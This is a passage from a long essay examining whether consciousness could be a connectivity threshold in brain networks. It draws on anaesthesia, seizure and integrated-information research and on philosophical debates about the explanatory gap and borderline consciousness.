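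They then modelled a whole brain as 68 regions, connected according to a map of its long-range fibres, and produced the slow waves of deep anaesthesia without altering the map. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) points out that the settings for anaesthesia also made the neurons' firing adapt six times as strongly, so the change in the synapses may not be the whole cause, although stronger adaptation isn't a change in wiring either.

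Consciousness therefore cannot depend on the anatomical graph alone. The natural alternative is a graph of momentary activity, with an edge between two regions whenever their activity rises and falls together. This is called functional connectivity, and it changes with the state of consciousness. Barttfeld, Uhrig and colleagues, in *Signature of consciousness in the dynamics of resting-state brain activity*, scanned monkeys awake and under propofol and sorted the connections between 82 cortical regions into seven recurring patterns. The pattern most similar to the anatomy occurred 16 per cent of the time in awake monkeys and 48 per cent under deep sedation. The two least similar patterns never occurred under sedation. *Dynamical structure-function correlations provide robust and generalizable signatures of consciousness in humans* (2024) found a similar dominance of the anatomical pattern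 in people under general anaesthesia and in deep sleep.

Some studies also find a loss of links, as a percolation model would predict. In *Changes in brain connectivity and neurovascular dynamics during dexmedetomidine-induced loss of consciousness*, functional connectivity fell in every brain network examined as people stopped responding and began to recover before they woke. *Response function as a quantitative measure of consciousness in brain dynamics* (2025) fitted a network model to recordings from the surface of the cortex and found that the model's connections became sparse under anaesthesia.

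But a graph of correlations is a poor substitute for a random graph. Long-range correlations persist under anaesthesia, and *Changes in Resting Neural Connectivity during Propofol Sedation* describes several earlier studies in which sedation increased connectivity between regions. Correlations can also be negative, and Barttfeld and colleagues found that anaesthesia removes most of the negative ones. A graph whose edges are either present or absent cannot distinguish negative correlations from positive ones.

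The number of edges also depends on a cut-off that the researcher chooses. *LSD alters dynamic integration and segregation in the human brain* compared functional with anatomical connections by keeping the same number of edges in both. This is sensible for that comparison, but it fixes the average degree, which would have to cross a threshold.

A further difficulty arises in the anaesthesia model of Zhou and colleagues, where a single parameter p controls how easily signals pass. A dominant rhythm appears in the activity that regions share when p falls to about 0.8, and cortical nodes synchronise only below 0.6. A network inferred from synchrony would therefore gain edges while the real links were failing.

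It might be better to draw an edge when activity in one part can influence another. Influence can disappear while the anatomy stays in place. According to *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022), this may happen early in deep sleep, when neurons keep switching between active and silent states and the dense connections within the cortex stop having any effect. Influence is harder to observe than correlation because researchers have to stimulate one part and see what happens elsewhere. Even a complete graph of influences might not be enough, because in integrated information theory the amount of consciousness, Φ, depends on which units are active as well as on how they are connected. In one of the paper's five-unit examples, switching one unit off raises Φ somewhat without changing any connection.

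### Whether more links can do harm

Generalised epileptic seizures are the best-known reason to doubt that more connection always helps. Dulko, Kilianski and colleagues (2026), in *Midline thalamic neurons show early hypersynchrony during absence seizures in mouse models*, recorded about 2,000 neurons across 26 brain structures. During seizures the average firing rate hardly changed, but neurons in most structures fired in a common rhythm of five or six cycles a second. In people, absence seizures coincide with impaired awareness. Generalised tonic–clonic seizures, which cause convulsions, can also involve synchronous discharges on both sides of the brain. *A practical guide to the updated seizure classification 2025* lists loss of consciousness as typical of them.

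If an edge means correlated activity, a brain in such a seizure seems to have more edges but less consciousness. The review *Consciousness in humans and non-human animals* suggests that excessive synchrony reduces consciousness by making the activity of different areas too similar.

This is strong evidence against monotonicity but not a strict counterexample. A strict counterexample would be an unconscious brain whose graph has every edge of a conscious brain's graph and some more, but a seizure may remove some edges while adding others. *Cortical local and long-range synchronization interplay in human absence seizure initiation* found that synchronisation between distant areas first fell and only later rose. In *Seizure Detection and Network Dynamics of Generalized Convulsive Seizures*, coupling between the thalamus and cortex fell during the seizure. Dominguez and colleagues found more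 synchrony between neighbouring areas than between distant ones, and warned that the idea of widespread "hypersynchronous" activity may be misleading.

A defender could therefore say that seizures destroy the links that matter, those through which one brain area influences another. Stimulating the brain during a seizure would test this, but according to the 2013 review, no such data were known.

Integrated information is a cleaner counterexample. A simple version takes the information that a network's present state carries about its next state and subtracts the information that each of two separate parts carries about its own next state. It uses the division that makes this difference smallest. Suppose a network has three units, and each turns on if at least one unit with an arrow to it was on a moment before. If the arrows form a one-way ring, each unit copies the one before it. With all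 eight starting states equally likely, the whole network carries three bits and the two parts together carry one, so the difference is two bits.

Adding the three arrows that run the other way makes four of the eight starting states lead to the same result, with every unit on, and reduces the difference to 1.2 bits. The effect is larger with eight units. A one-way ring still scores two bits, but if every unit has an arrow to every other, 247 of the 256 starting states lead to every unit being on, and the score cannot exceed 0.33 bits.

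*Measuring Integrated Information* (2018) compared six measures of this kind on networks whose units take continuous values. Among the networks tested, all six measures were lowest for a fully connected network of eight units, and most were highest for a one-way ring. On Erdős–Rényi random networks, five of the six were highest at an intermediate density of links. But these comparisons held overall coupling constant, so each link had a strength of 0.9 in the ring and only about 0.13 in the fully connected network. The calculation with on-off units avoids this complication because adding arrows doesn't weaken the existing ones.

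A defender could repair the argument by claiming monotonicity only over a limited range. *The Global Dynamical Complexity of the Human Brain Network* (2016) supports this for one measure, which grew as coupling approached 0.3023, the critical value beyond which the model is no longer stable. In *Integrated information as a common signature of dynamical and information-processing complexity* (2021), integrated information peaked at the transition between disorder and synchrony in a set of coupled oscillators and was low on both sides. The defender could say that healthy brains stay on the rising side of such a peak.

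The general theorem no longer applies if a property requires enough links but not too many. Such a property combines two monotone properties, one that links create and one that they destroy. Each has a threshold, but the combination may never become likely. For example, the probability that a random graph has exactly one triangle peaks at 37 per cent, at an average degree of about 1.8, and then falls. Having a giant component without being connected is also such a combination, but in a random graph with a million vertices it is almost certain at average degrees from roughly one to 14. A theory of consciousness would be needed to determine which of these cases consciousness resembles.

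### Whether the parts are interchangeable

The cerebellum contains about 69 billion of the human brain's 86 billion neurons, but a person can be conscious without one. ScienceAlert's *This woman lived 24 years without knowing she was missing her entire cerebellum* describes a patient in China who, according to her mother, could not speak intelligibly until she was six or walk unaided until she was seven. *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria Associated with Rare Variants* cautions that behavioural data on such people are sparse and inconsistent, partly because many die young. These people differ greatly in how well they move and think, but one conscious patient is enough to show that the cerebellum is not necessary for consciousness.

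Much smaller losses elsewhere can make a person unconscious. In 2016 David Fischer and colleagues compared 12 brainstem injuries that had caused coma with 24 that had not. Ten of the 12 involved one small area of the upper brainstem, but only one of the 24 did. In *Impaired consciousness in temporal lobe seizures*, Englot, Yang and colleagues (2010) explain that people lose consciousness when a disorder either affects large areas of the cortex on both sides or disrupts the deeper systems that keep the cortex aroused. Location matters within the cortex too. In *Altered synchrony and loss of consciousness during frontal lobe seizures*, loss of consciousness correlated with changes in synchrony involving the prefrontal and parietal areas but not the premotor cortex.

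Unequal effects of damage don't by themselves refute symmetry. Connectedness is a symmetric property, yet removing the hub of a star disconnects all the other vertices from one another, while removing any other vertex leaves the rest connected. A defender can say that the arousal centres are hubs and the cerebellum is a side branch. But that defence abandons the uniform random graph, in which losing 80 per cent of the vertices cuts the average degree by 80 per cent whichever vertices are lost, and losing a few has little effect.

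Symmetry fails more clearly if we exchange two parts without changing the graph. The model circuit of Sacha and colleagues has 8,000 excitatory and 2,000 inhibitory neurons. Swapping an excitatory neuron with an inhibitory one changes no links, but signals from the excitatory neuron's old position now suppress the neighbours they used to activate. A property that depends on activity can therefore change even though the graph is the same.

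The best repair is to require symmetry only among neurons of the same type or region. A threshold still exists, because Bollobás and Thomason's theorem does not use symmetry, but the guarantee that the transition is narrow becomes weaker. The proof of narrowness relies on every possible link having the same influence on the property, and under the weaker condition this holds only for links of the same class. If the neurons form two equal groups, the links inside one group make up a quarter of all possible links, so the guaranteed steepness falls to a quarter. If one group has 1,000 of a million neurons, the links inside it make up a millionth of the total, and the guarantee is too weak to be useful.

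In the extreme case, consciousness might require one particular link, such as a pathway from the brainstem. The probability of consciousness could then never exceed p, the probability of that link. Even full symmetry wouldn't ensure a sharp threshold for a brain, because the theorem, as Akhmejanova and Kupavskii state it, does not cover networks as sparse as the brain.

### Links that depend on one another

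Links between real neurons are not independent. In 2005 Sen Song and colleagues found that pairs of neurons in the rat's visual cortex were connected in both directions about four times as often as they would be if links were independent. On a larger scale, *Hierarchical Multiscale Structure-Function Coupling for Brain Connectome Integration* (2026) describes a brain made of modules within modules, with dense short-range connections inside them and longer fibres between them.

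Development and learning both shape this structure. Zdravko Petanjek and colleagues reported in 2011 that neurons in the prefrontal cortex have two to three times as many spines, the small outgrowths where most excitatory synapses form, in childhood as in adulthood. Development therefore removes many spines. Learning adds connections at particular places. Tonghui Xu and colleagues found in 2009 that mice began forming new spines in the motor cortex within an hour of starting to practise reaching for food.

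Selection can also favour some arrangements over others. In *Integrated information increases with fitness in the evolution of animats* (2011), simulated agents evolved to navigate a maze, and their integrated information rose as they became better at it. The arrangement of units can greatly affect integrated information. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, two six-unit networks each form a single integrated whole, but Φ is 7.65 for a one-way ring and 6,747 for a lattice of specialised units.

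A process that selects its links can also reach a property far sooner than chance would. In Akhmejanova and Kupavskii's process, forming a first triangle among a million vertices takes on the order of a million rounds when the builder is offered one random link per round, and on the order of 10,000 when the builder can choose from 1,000. Predicting a network's properties therefore requires knowing how its links formed as well as how many there are.

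Percolation offers a good repair because it takes the wiring as given, however it arose, and treats only which links are working at a given moment as random, as Zhou and colleagues do when they draw each link's weight independently. Bollobás and Thomason's proof works for any fixed list of possible links, and De Silva and Gao's version covers unequal probabilities that are scaled by a common factor. A monotone property would still have a threshold, but its location would depend on the wiring, and its width would no longer be guaranteed because the wiring isn't symmetric.

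This repair still requires the links to fail independently, but a drug or a change in arousal affects many synapses at once. Suppose, as an extreme case, that all links worked or failed together, with probability p of working. Any property that the full network has and the empty network lacks would then have probability p, so its probability would rise linearly, without a threshold.

If edges represent correlations, they can't be independent. When A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, the correlation between A and C must be at least 0.62. If every correlation above 0.6 counts as an edge, then A and C must also be connected.

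It is also doubtful that a single parameter can describe how the brain leaves wakefulness. According to *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics*, functional connectivity follows the anatomy more closely under propofol and in deep sleep, but not under ketamine. Different drugs may therefore change the waking brain in different ways. If a drug weakens some links and strengthens others, monotonicity doesn't determine whether the property becomes more or less likely.

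*Deep Learning Methods in Neuroscience* (2026) cites findings that the same patient can have different experiences of dreaming at the same level of propofol sedation, so the dose does not determine the experience. A defender could reply that p describes the brain's momentary state rather than the dose, but someone would then have to measure p without using consciousness as the indicator. Otherwise, no observation could contradict the claim that consciousness appears at a critical p.

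### 85 billion neurons or 82 regions

The brain is easily large enough if the vertices are neurons, because a random graph with 85 billion vertices has an extremely narrow critical window. But the studies that connect brain networks with consciousness mostly use brain regions as vertices. Barttfeld and colleagues used 82 regions. For a random graph of that size, the window would run from an average degree of about 0.08 to 1.92, so even a perfectly random network would change only gradually.

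Bollobás and Thomason's theorem rests on an inequality that holds for networks of any size, but for a small, dense network the inequality does not guarantee a sudden rise in a property's probability. If the property has a 50 per cent chance of holding at p = 0.3, overlaying three copies of the network shows that it has at least an 87.5 per cent chance at p = 0.9. The argument cannot use a fourth copy, because the bound would then require p to exceed 1.

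Fixing this by making neurons the vertices would require recording the links between 85 billion neurons as they change from moment to moment, which nobody can do. Sacha and colleagues call even simulating the whole brain at the level of single cells "an insurmountable challenge", so they use averages for each region.

A threshold found for regions also can't be assumed to hold for neurons. If 85 billion neurons had only 42,500 random links between them, at least 99.9999 per cent of the neurons would have no link at all. But if those neurons were divided into 82 equal regions, and two regions counted as linked when at least one link ran between them, the graph of regions would have about a 99 per cent chance of being complete, with every region linked to every other. A stricter rule for linking regions would change the region threshold.

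## Whether a connectivity threshold could explain experience

Suppose brains did meet all these conditions, and every patient given an anaesthetic lost consciousness exactly when the average number of working links per neuron fell below one. Philosophers would still disagree about whether this threshold explained why anyone has experiences at all.

### What the links leave unexplained

In *Materialism and Qualia*, Levine (1983) compared the statement that heat is the motion of molecules with the statement that pain is the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre. People knew heat as whatever makes mercury expand in a thermometer, makes some gases rise and feels warm. Physics explains all of this by the motion of molecules, except the feeling of warmth. The firing of C-fibres may similarly explain how an injury makes someone pull away. But people also know pain by how it feels, and nothing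 about C-fibres explains why their firing should feel that way rather than another. Levine called this an explanatory gap.

The giant component resembles heat in that lower-level facts settle whether it is present. Components are defined by edges, so a list of all the edges settles whether one of them contains half of the vertices, and it would be a contradiction for a second graph with the same edges to lack such a component. It does not seem contradictory for a second brain to have the same working links as a conscious one but no experience. Philosophers use the term "zombie" for a creature that is physically identical to a conscious being but has no experience. Few think that zombies exist, but many think that the idea is coherent.

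Chalmers (2002) argues in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature* that no physical description implies facts about experience. Physical theories describe structure, meaning how things are arranged, and dynamics, meaning how they change and affect one another. In his view, such descriptions imply only further facts about structure and dynamics, and facts about experience are not of this kind. Chalmers grants that complex systems can have surprising large-scale properties, but he points out that these are still patterns of arrangement and behaviour. The giant component, for example, may be unexpected, but it consists entirely of links.

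Chalmers later proposed defining spatial and temporal terms by the experiences of space and time that things cause. According to *The Compatibility of the Structure-and-Dynamics Argument and Phenomenal Functionalism about Space* (2018), critics have argued that structural facts would then trivially imply facts about experience. This objection doesn't support explaining experience by connectivity, since vertices and edges have no positions and their definitions don't mention experience.

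Defenders of emergence often cite the liquidity of water. Strawson, in *Realistic Monism*, accepts the example but considers it a poor model for experience. Molecules that slide past one another instead of locking into a lattice simply are a liquid, and the whole explanation uses one family of concepts, such as shape, mass, charge and motion. Strawson says it is as easy to get a liquid from molecules as a cricket team from eleven things that are not cricket teams. Getting a giant component from edges is easy in the same way, though the proof takes more work. For a closer parallel to experience, he imagines someone claiming that points with no size can add up to things that have size.

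Strawson concludes that the basic constituents of matter must already involve experience, but a connectivity threshold would explain no more even if he were right. Philip Goff objects that Strawson's view also needs a brute emergence, from the tiny experiences of particles to the experience of a whole person. Connecting all the parts of a network would not explain how their separate experiences combine into one. Conscious Entities' *Phlegm theory* (2016) likewise dismisses the idea that linking faint instances of awareness explains a stronger one.

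One could instead accept the connection between the threshold and experience as a basic law of nature. Levine allows that the strength of gravity may have no deeper explanation, but he finds it odd that a basic fact should appear only in highly organised systems. A law that experience begins at one working link per neuron would be odd in the same way.

Levine inferred only that physical accounts leave experience unexplained, not that experience is non-physical. *Reductive explanation and the ‘explanatory gap’* contrasts him with philosophers such as Frank Jackson and Chalmers, who do conclude that it is non-physical. According to Closer To Truth's *Levine’s Explanatory Gap*, Levine has moved toward strong emergentism in later work.

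### Functions, identities and illusions

Functionalists hold that a state counts as pain because of what it does, so an explanation of everything it does leaves nothing out. According to an essay at Reducing Suffering, Daniel Dennett and Marvin Minsky think that even asking how neurons "give rise" to feelings treats consciousness as something separate from the brain's operations. Dennett compares the apparent gap between brain activity and feelings to an old worry about life. He thinks someone who understood how organisms grow, repair themselves and reproduce would be mistaken to insist that life itself was still unexplained.

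Functionalists can also attribute the gap to how crude current descriptions of the functions are. "Access, report and control" leaves out much of what a full account of pain would include, such as how it seizes attention, spoils other pleasures, resists distraction and changes what a person later fears. It is easy to imagine a system that performs the three listed functions without feeling pain, but it may not be possible to imagine one that fits the full account without feeling it.

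Chalmers replies that the comparison with life fails. People who believed in a special life force mostly doubted that physical processes could perform the functions of life, and the doubt went away once biologists showed how they could. Experience is different because people know of it from their own case, before they have any theory about functions. Functionalists answer that this begs the question, because they dispute that such knowledge is of anything beyond functions.

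If functionalists are right, the threshold helps explain experience only through what the newly connected brain can do. The philosopher Ned Block imagined the entire population of China organised to carry out all the functions of a mind in pain. Most people doubt that the nation would be in pain. A functionalist has to say that it would, and that intuitions about such a strange system are unreliable. But functionalists don't have to say that China's telephone network is in pain merely because it connects everyone.

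Identity theorists accept that nobody can derive experience from facts about the brain, but deny that this is a problem. One can give evidence that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens, or explain why people once thought they were two men, but one cannot explain why Twain was Clemens. If experience simply is a certain kind of network activity, then it is likewise a mistake to ask why the two occur together, because they are the same thing.

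Chalmers objects that other scientific identities do follow from more basic facts. Someone who knew every physical fact could work out that water is H2O, because H2O fills the lakes and falls as rain. The identity of experience with brain activity would have to be a basic principle, and elsewhere in science only fundamental laws have that status. Identity theorists such as Brian Loar respond that the difference lies in our concepts. We recognise our own pain directly but think about neurons by description, so no derivation could connect the two concepts even if they refer to the same thing. This is a serious reply because, if it is right, there would seem to be a gap whether or not experience is physical.

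But a threshold would not settle what the identity theorist should identify experience with. In a random graph, a giant component, a path through a fixed share of the vertices and a large 2-core all appear at an average degree of one. If patients always woke at that point, experience could be identical with any of the three. Experiments on differently wired networks might narrow the choice, since a large tree has a giant component but no 2-core. Levine describes a harder problem. Suppose aliens whose nervous systems run on hydraulic valves behave just as we do when injured. Evidence from humans cannot show whether pain is the firing of C-fibres or a broader kind of state that includes the opening of valves. Nor could it show whether experience needs a threshold in a network of neurons specifically or in a network of any kind.

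Illusionists hold that experience, as people usually think of it, does not exist, and that the task is to explain why everyone is so sure it does. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano proposes such a project. Conscious Entities reports that he looks for the answer in metacognition, the brain's representation of its own workings. Suppose neuroscientists could trace every cause of a person's conviction that pain has an inexplicable feel, and none of these causes was an inexplicable feel. The person would have had the same conviction without such a feel, so the conviction would be poor evidence that the feel exists.

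Chalmers accepts that an illusionist account might remove the reason to attribute experience to other people, but he denies that it removes each person's reason to believe in their own. A giant component has no beliefs about itself, so a connectivity threshold would interest an illusionist only if crossing it enabled the brain to form the mistaken belief that it has experience.

Others expect the gap to close as science advances. Thomas Nagel compared our position with that of the early Greek philosophers, who could not have understood how matter could be energy. That may be right, but the history of random graphs offers no precedent. Mathematicians already had every concept involved when they proved that a giant component appears, whereas on Nagel's comparison, an explanation of experience would need concepts that nobody has yet.

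### Why access is different

The argument for a gap does not apply to access consciousness. Chalmers calls explaining the ability to report information or use it to control behaviour an "easy" problem, meaning that identifying a mechanism that performs the function is enough to solve it. Information counts as accessible partly because it can reach the systems that use it, so a change in connectivity can be part of that mechanism.

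For example, suppose that information about a face counts as accessible when it can travel from the module that recognises faces to those for speech, memory and movement. In a large random graph, four modules chosen in advance all lie in the giant component with probability S⁴, where S is the component's share of the vertices. This probability is practically zero below the threshold, 0.1 per cent at an average degree of 1.1, 40 per cent at 2 and 78 per cent at 3. These figures follow from the edges alone, and once someone has derived them, it makes no sense to ask why information that can reach the speech module is available for speech.

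Connectivity thresholds are not a complete theory of access. In a waking brain, most information could reach most other parts of the brain, yet people can report only a little of it at any moment, so some mechanism must also select what gets through. This selection is another function that neuroscientists can try to explain with their usual methods.

In *Reply to Stanislas Dehaene*, Harris asks why synchrony between distant brain regions should make the difference between conscious and unconscious processing, and why it should take 300 milliseconds. If the question is about access, it has a straightforward kind of answer, because signals need time to travel and build up, and a region can't use information it hasn't received. This answer leaves the question open if it is about experience.

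### A grid that may be conscious

Supporters of integrated information theory try to avoid the gap by starting with features of experience and looking for physical properties that match them. Ellia, Hendren and colleagues (2021), in *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity*, argue that science should account for experience itself and not just the objective properties that accompany it. But the theory also equates the amount of consciousness in a system with a single number, Φ, which makes it a good test of whether consciousness could be a network quantity.

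The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a counterexample in his 2014 piece *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*. He sets aside why experience exists and asks only which physical systems have it, a question he calls the Pretty-Hard Problem. He thinks an acceptable answer must at least get the clear cases right, such as that people are more conscious than DVD players.

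To compute his version of Φ, one divides a system into two parts, A and B, sets A's inputs at random while holding B's fixed, and measures in bits how much B's outputs vary. One then does the same in the other direction and adds the two results. Φ is this total for the division where the connection is weakest relative to the size of the smaller part.

Aaronson's system takes a list of numbers, treats them as the coefficients of a polynomial and calculates its value at several points. With three numbers a, b and c, the outputs are the remainders when a + b + c, a + 2b + 4c and a + 3b + 9c are divided by a large prime. Every output depends on every input. In larger versions too, the two parts of any split depend on each other as much as parts of those sizes can. After a small change to avoid ties between splits, Φ equals half the information the system holds. With about 10^14 numbers, Φ would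 exceed any plausible value for a human brain. Yet the system only evaluates polynomials, an operation that CD and DVD players use to correct errors.

A sparse network of simple logic gates, with about three links each, can also integrate a great deal of information if it forms an expander graph, in which every small set of gates has links to a larger set of others. Placing the links at random usually produces an expander, so according to the theory, a sparse random network of logic gates would be highly conscious. Aaronson comments that the brain might be an expander, but that being an expander isn't enough to make a network a brain.

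Tononi accepted this consequence and went further. As Aaronson, in *Giulio Tononi and Me*, recounts, Tononi replied that even a flat square grid of XOR gates would be conscious if it were large enough. An XOR gate gives the output 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The number of links between the two halves of a network shows why its shape matters:

| Arrangement of a million gates | Fewest links between two halves | Growth of Φ with the number of gates n |
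|---|---|---|
| Line | 1 | stays bounded |
| Square grid | 1,000 | like √n |
| Expander graph | a fixed share of all links | like n |

All three networks are connected, so each one's largest component contains every gate. Φ therefore measures a difference that component size doesn't, but it leads to strange results. Pruss (2024), in *A bit more fun with Integrated Information Theory*, notes that the grid keeps its high Φ even if every gate stays at 0 and nothing ever happens. Pautz (2015), in *What is Integrated Information Theory a Theory Of?*, points out that a grid with ten times the Φ of your brain would have ten times your amount of consciousness. Since Φ grows like √n, a grid whose Φ equalled your brain's would need a hundred times as many gates to reach that level.

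Tononi argued that common sense has no authority on what is conscious, since people also once thought it was common sense that the Sun went round the Earth. Aaronson answered with a comparison to temperature. If a new thermometer reads lower in boiling water than in ice, it isn't measuring temperature, because boiling water and ice are part of what people mean by hot and cold. In the same way, he argued, part of what people mean by "conscious" is that humans are conscious and DVD players aren't.

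Tononi also appealed to the experience of looking at a blank wall. The experience seems empty but contains a rich structure of places, directions and distances, and he argued that a grid's causal connections have the same structure. Aaronson replied that seeing a wall is different from being one. He added that the experience of looking at a rope also has a structure, since every point is to the left or right of every other, yet a line of gates has almost no consciousness according to Tononi's theory.

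Tononi cited the cerebellum as evidence for the theory, because it has few connections between its modules and its loss hardly affects consciousness. This is the weakest part of his reply. Patients without a cerebellum show that their own consciousness doesn't depend on it, but a cerebellum can't report whether it has experiences of its own. Tononi has to rely on the common-sense judgment that it has none, and he rejects the same kind of judgment about the grid.

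Aaronson's argument does not strictly refute the theory. Pautz (2018), in *What is IIT?*, observes that critics see the conscious grid as an absurdity while supporters see it as a discovery, and he does not think the objection is decisive. No experiment could show which side is right, because a grid can't report anything. A conscious grid would have experience without access, and the theory also allows access with almost no experience. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, say that a digital computer would experience next to nothing even if it faithfully simulated a human brain. Evidence about what a system can report therefore could not confirm the theory in either case.

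### Whether experience can be borderline

A threshold might seem more useful for a different question: whether a creature can be neither definitely conscious nor definitely unconscious. Being drowsy or confused doesn't count as such a case. As The Brains Blog's *The Negative Semantic Argument* puts it, wakefulness comes in degrees, but being half awake still definitely feels like something.

Simon, in *Vagueness and Zombies*, argues that there are no borderline cases of consciousness. He compares consciousness to a light, which may be dim but is on if it shines at all. His argument starts from ordinary vague words such as "tall". A man who is five feet ten inches tall may be a borderline case, and any competent speaker who learns his height can see why. Simon thinks that every borderline case has a description that makes its borderline status clear in this way. But if zombies are conceivable,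 a purely physical description can't make it clear that a creature is borderline conscious, because the same description might fit a zombie, which definitely has no experience. Simon argues that no other kind of description can make it clear either.

Simon builds on the work of Michael Antony, who held that the concept of consciousness includes no quantity that could vary to produce borderline cases, as the number of hairs on a head does for baldness. Simon thinks Antony's test for vagueness is too weak as stated and probably too strong as intended. Schwitzgebel (2021) recalls in *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* that Tye once accepted borderline cases. In a 2021 book, Tye argued instead that consciousness has a core that is not vague.

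Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, argues instead that consciousness has borderline cases. He reasons by elimination, since the alternatives are that nothing is conscious, that everything is, or that there is a sharp line. He sets aside the first two and finds a sharp line implausible, because nearly every scientific theory bases consciousness on something that comes in degrees, such as how widely the brain shares information. A sharp line could mean that one species of toad was conscious while a nearly identical one was not. Some object that nobody can imagine a borderline experience. He replies that this objection unfairly demands a definite idea of what it is like to be in a state that is not definitely like anything.

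Schwitzgebel also rejects what he calls the Perfectly Sharp Phase Transition View, on which consciousness switches on as suddenly as water freezes. The mathematics of random graphs supports him on this point, because a steep transition narrows the borderline region without removing it. Suppose the average number of working links per vertex rose steadily from zero to two over a minute as a patient woke. In a random graph with 86 billion vertices, the critical window would last about a twentieth of a second. With the 279 neurons of the mapped worm network, it would last about 37 seconds.

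In an infinite network, the threshold fits Simon's image of the light very well, because the giant component's share of the vertices is zero below the threshold and positive, however small, above it. In a finite network, the largest component always contains a positive share of the vertices, even if it is a single neuron, so if any positive share counted as "on", every finite network would be conscious.

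A higher cut-off gives a sharp line in a finite network, but somebody has to choose it, and the graph provides no reason to prefer 50 per cent of the vertices to 49. Simon admits that materialists cannot use his argument to pick out the right candidate. A basic law of nature could determine the right one, but then the law, rather than the network, would make the line sharp.

None of this proves that experience has borderline cases. Simon sees the mismatch between gradual change in brains and experience without borderline cases as a problem for materialism, so he could accept that brains change gradually and conclude that experience is not simply a feature of brains. Schwitzgebel's conclusion depends on his assumption that experience is like other natural properties that have a graded basis.

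In a finite network, the 3-core gives a sharper line than the giant component does, because the 3-core is usually already large when a single edge completes it, so there is no size cut-off to choose. But this assumes that every edge is either present or absent. A real synapse may pass on nine signals in ten or only one in a hundred, and it is unclear how unreliable it can be and still count as an edge. If the edge that completes the 3-core is a borderline case, it is also unclear whether the network has a 3-core.
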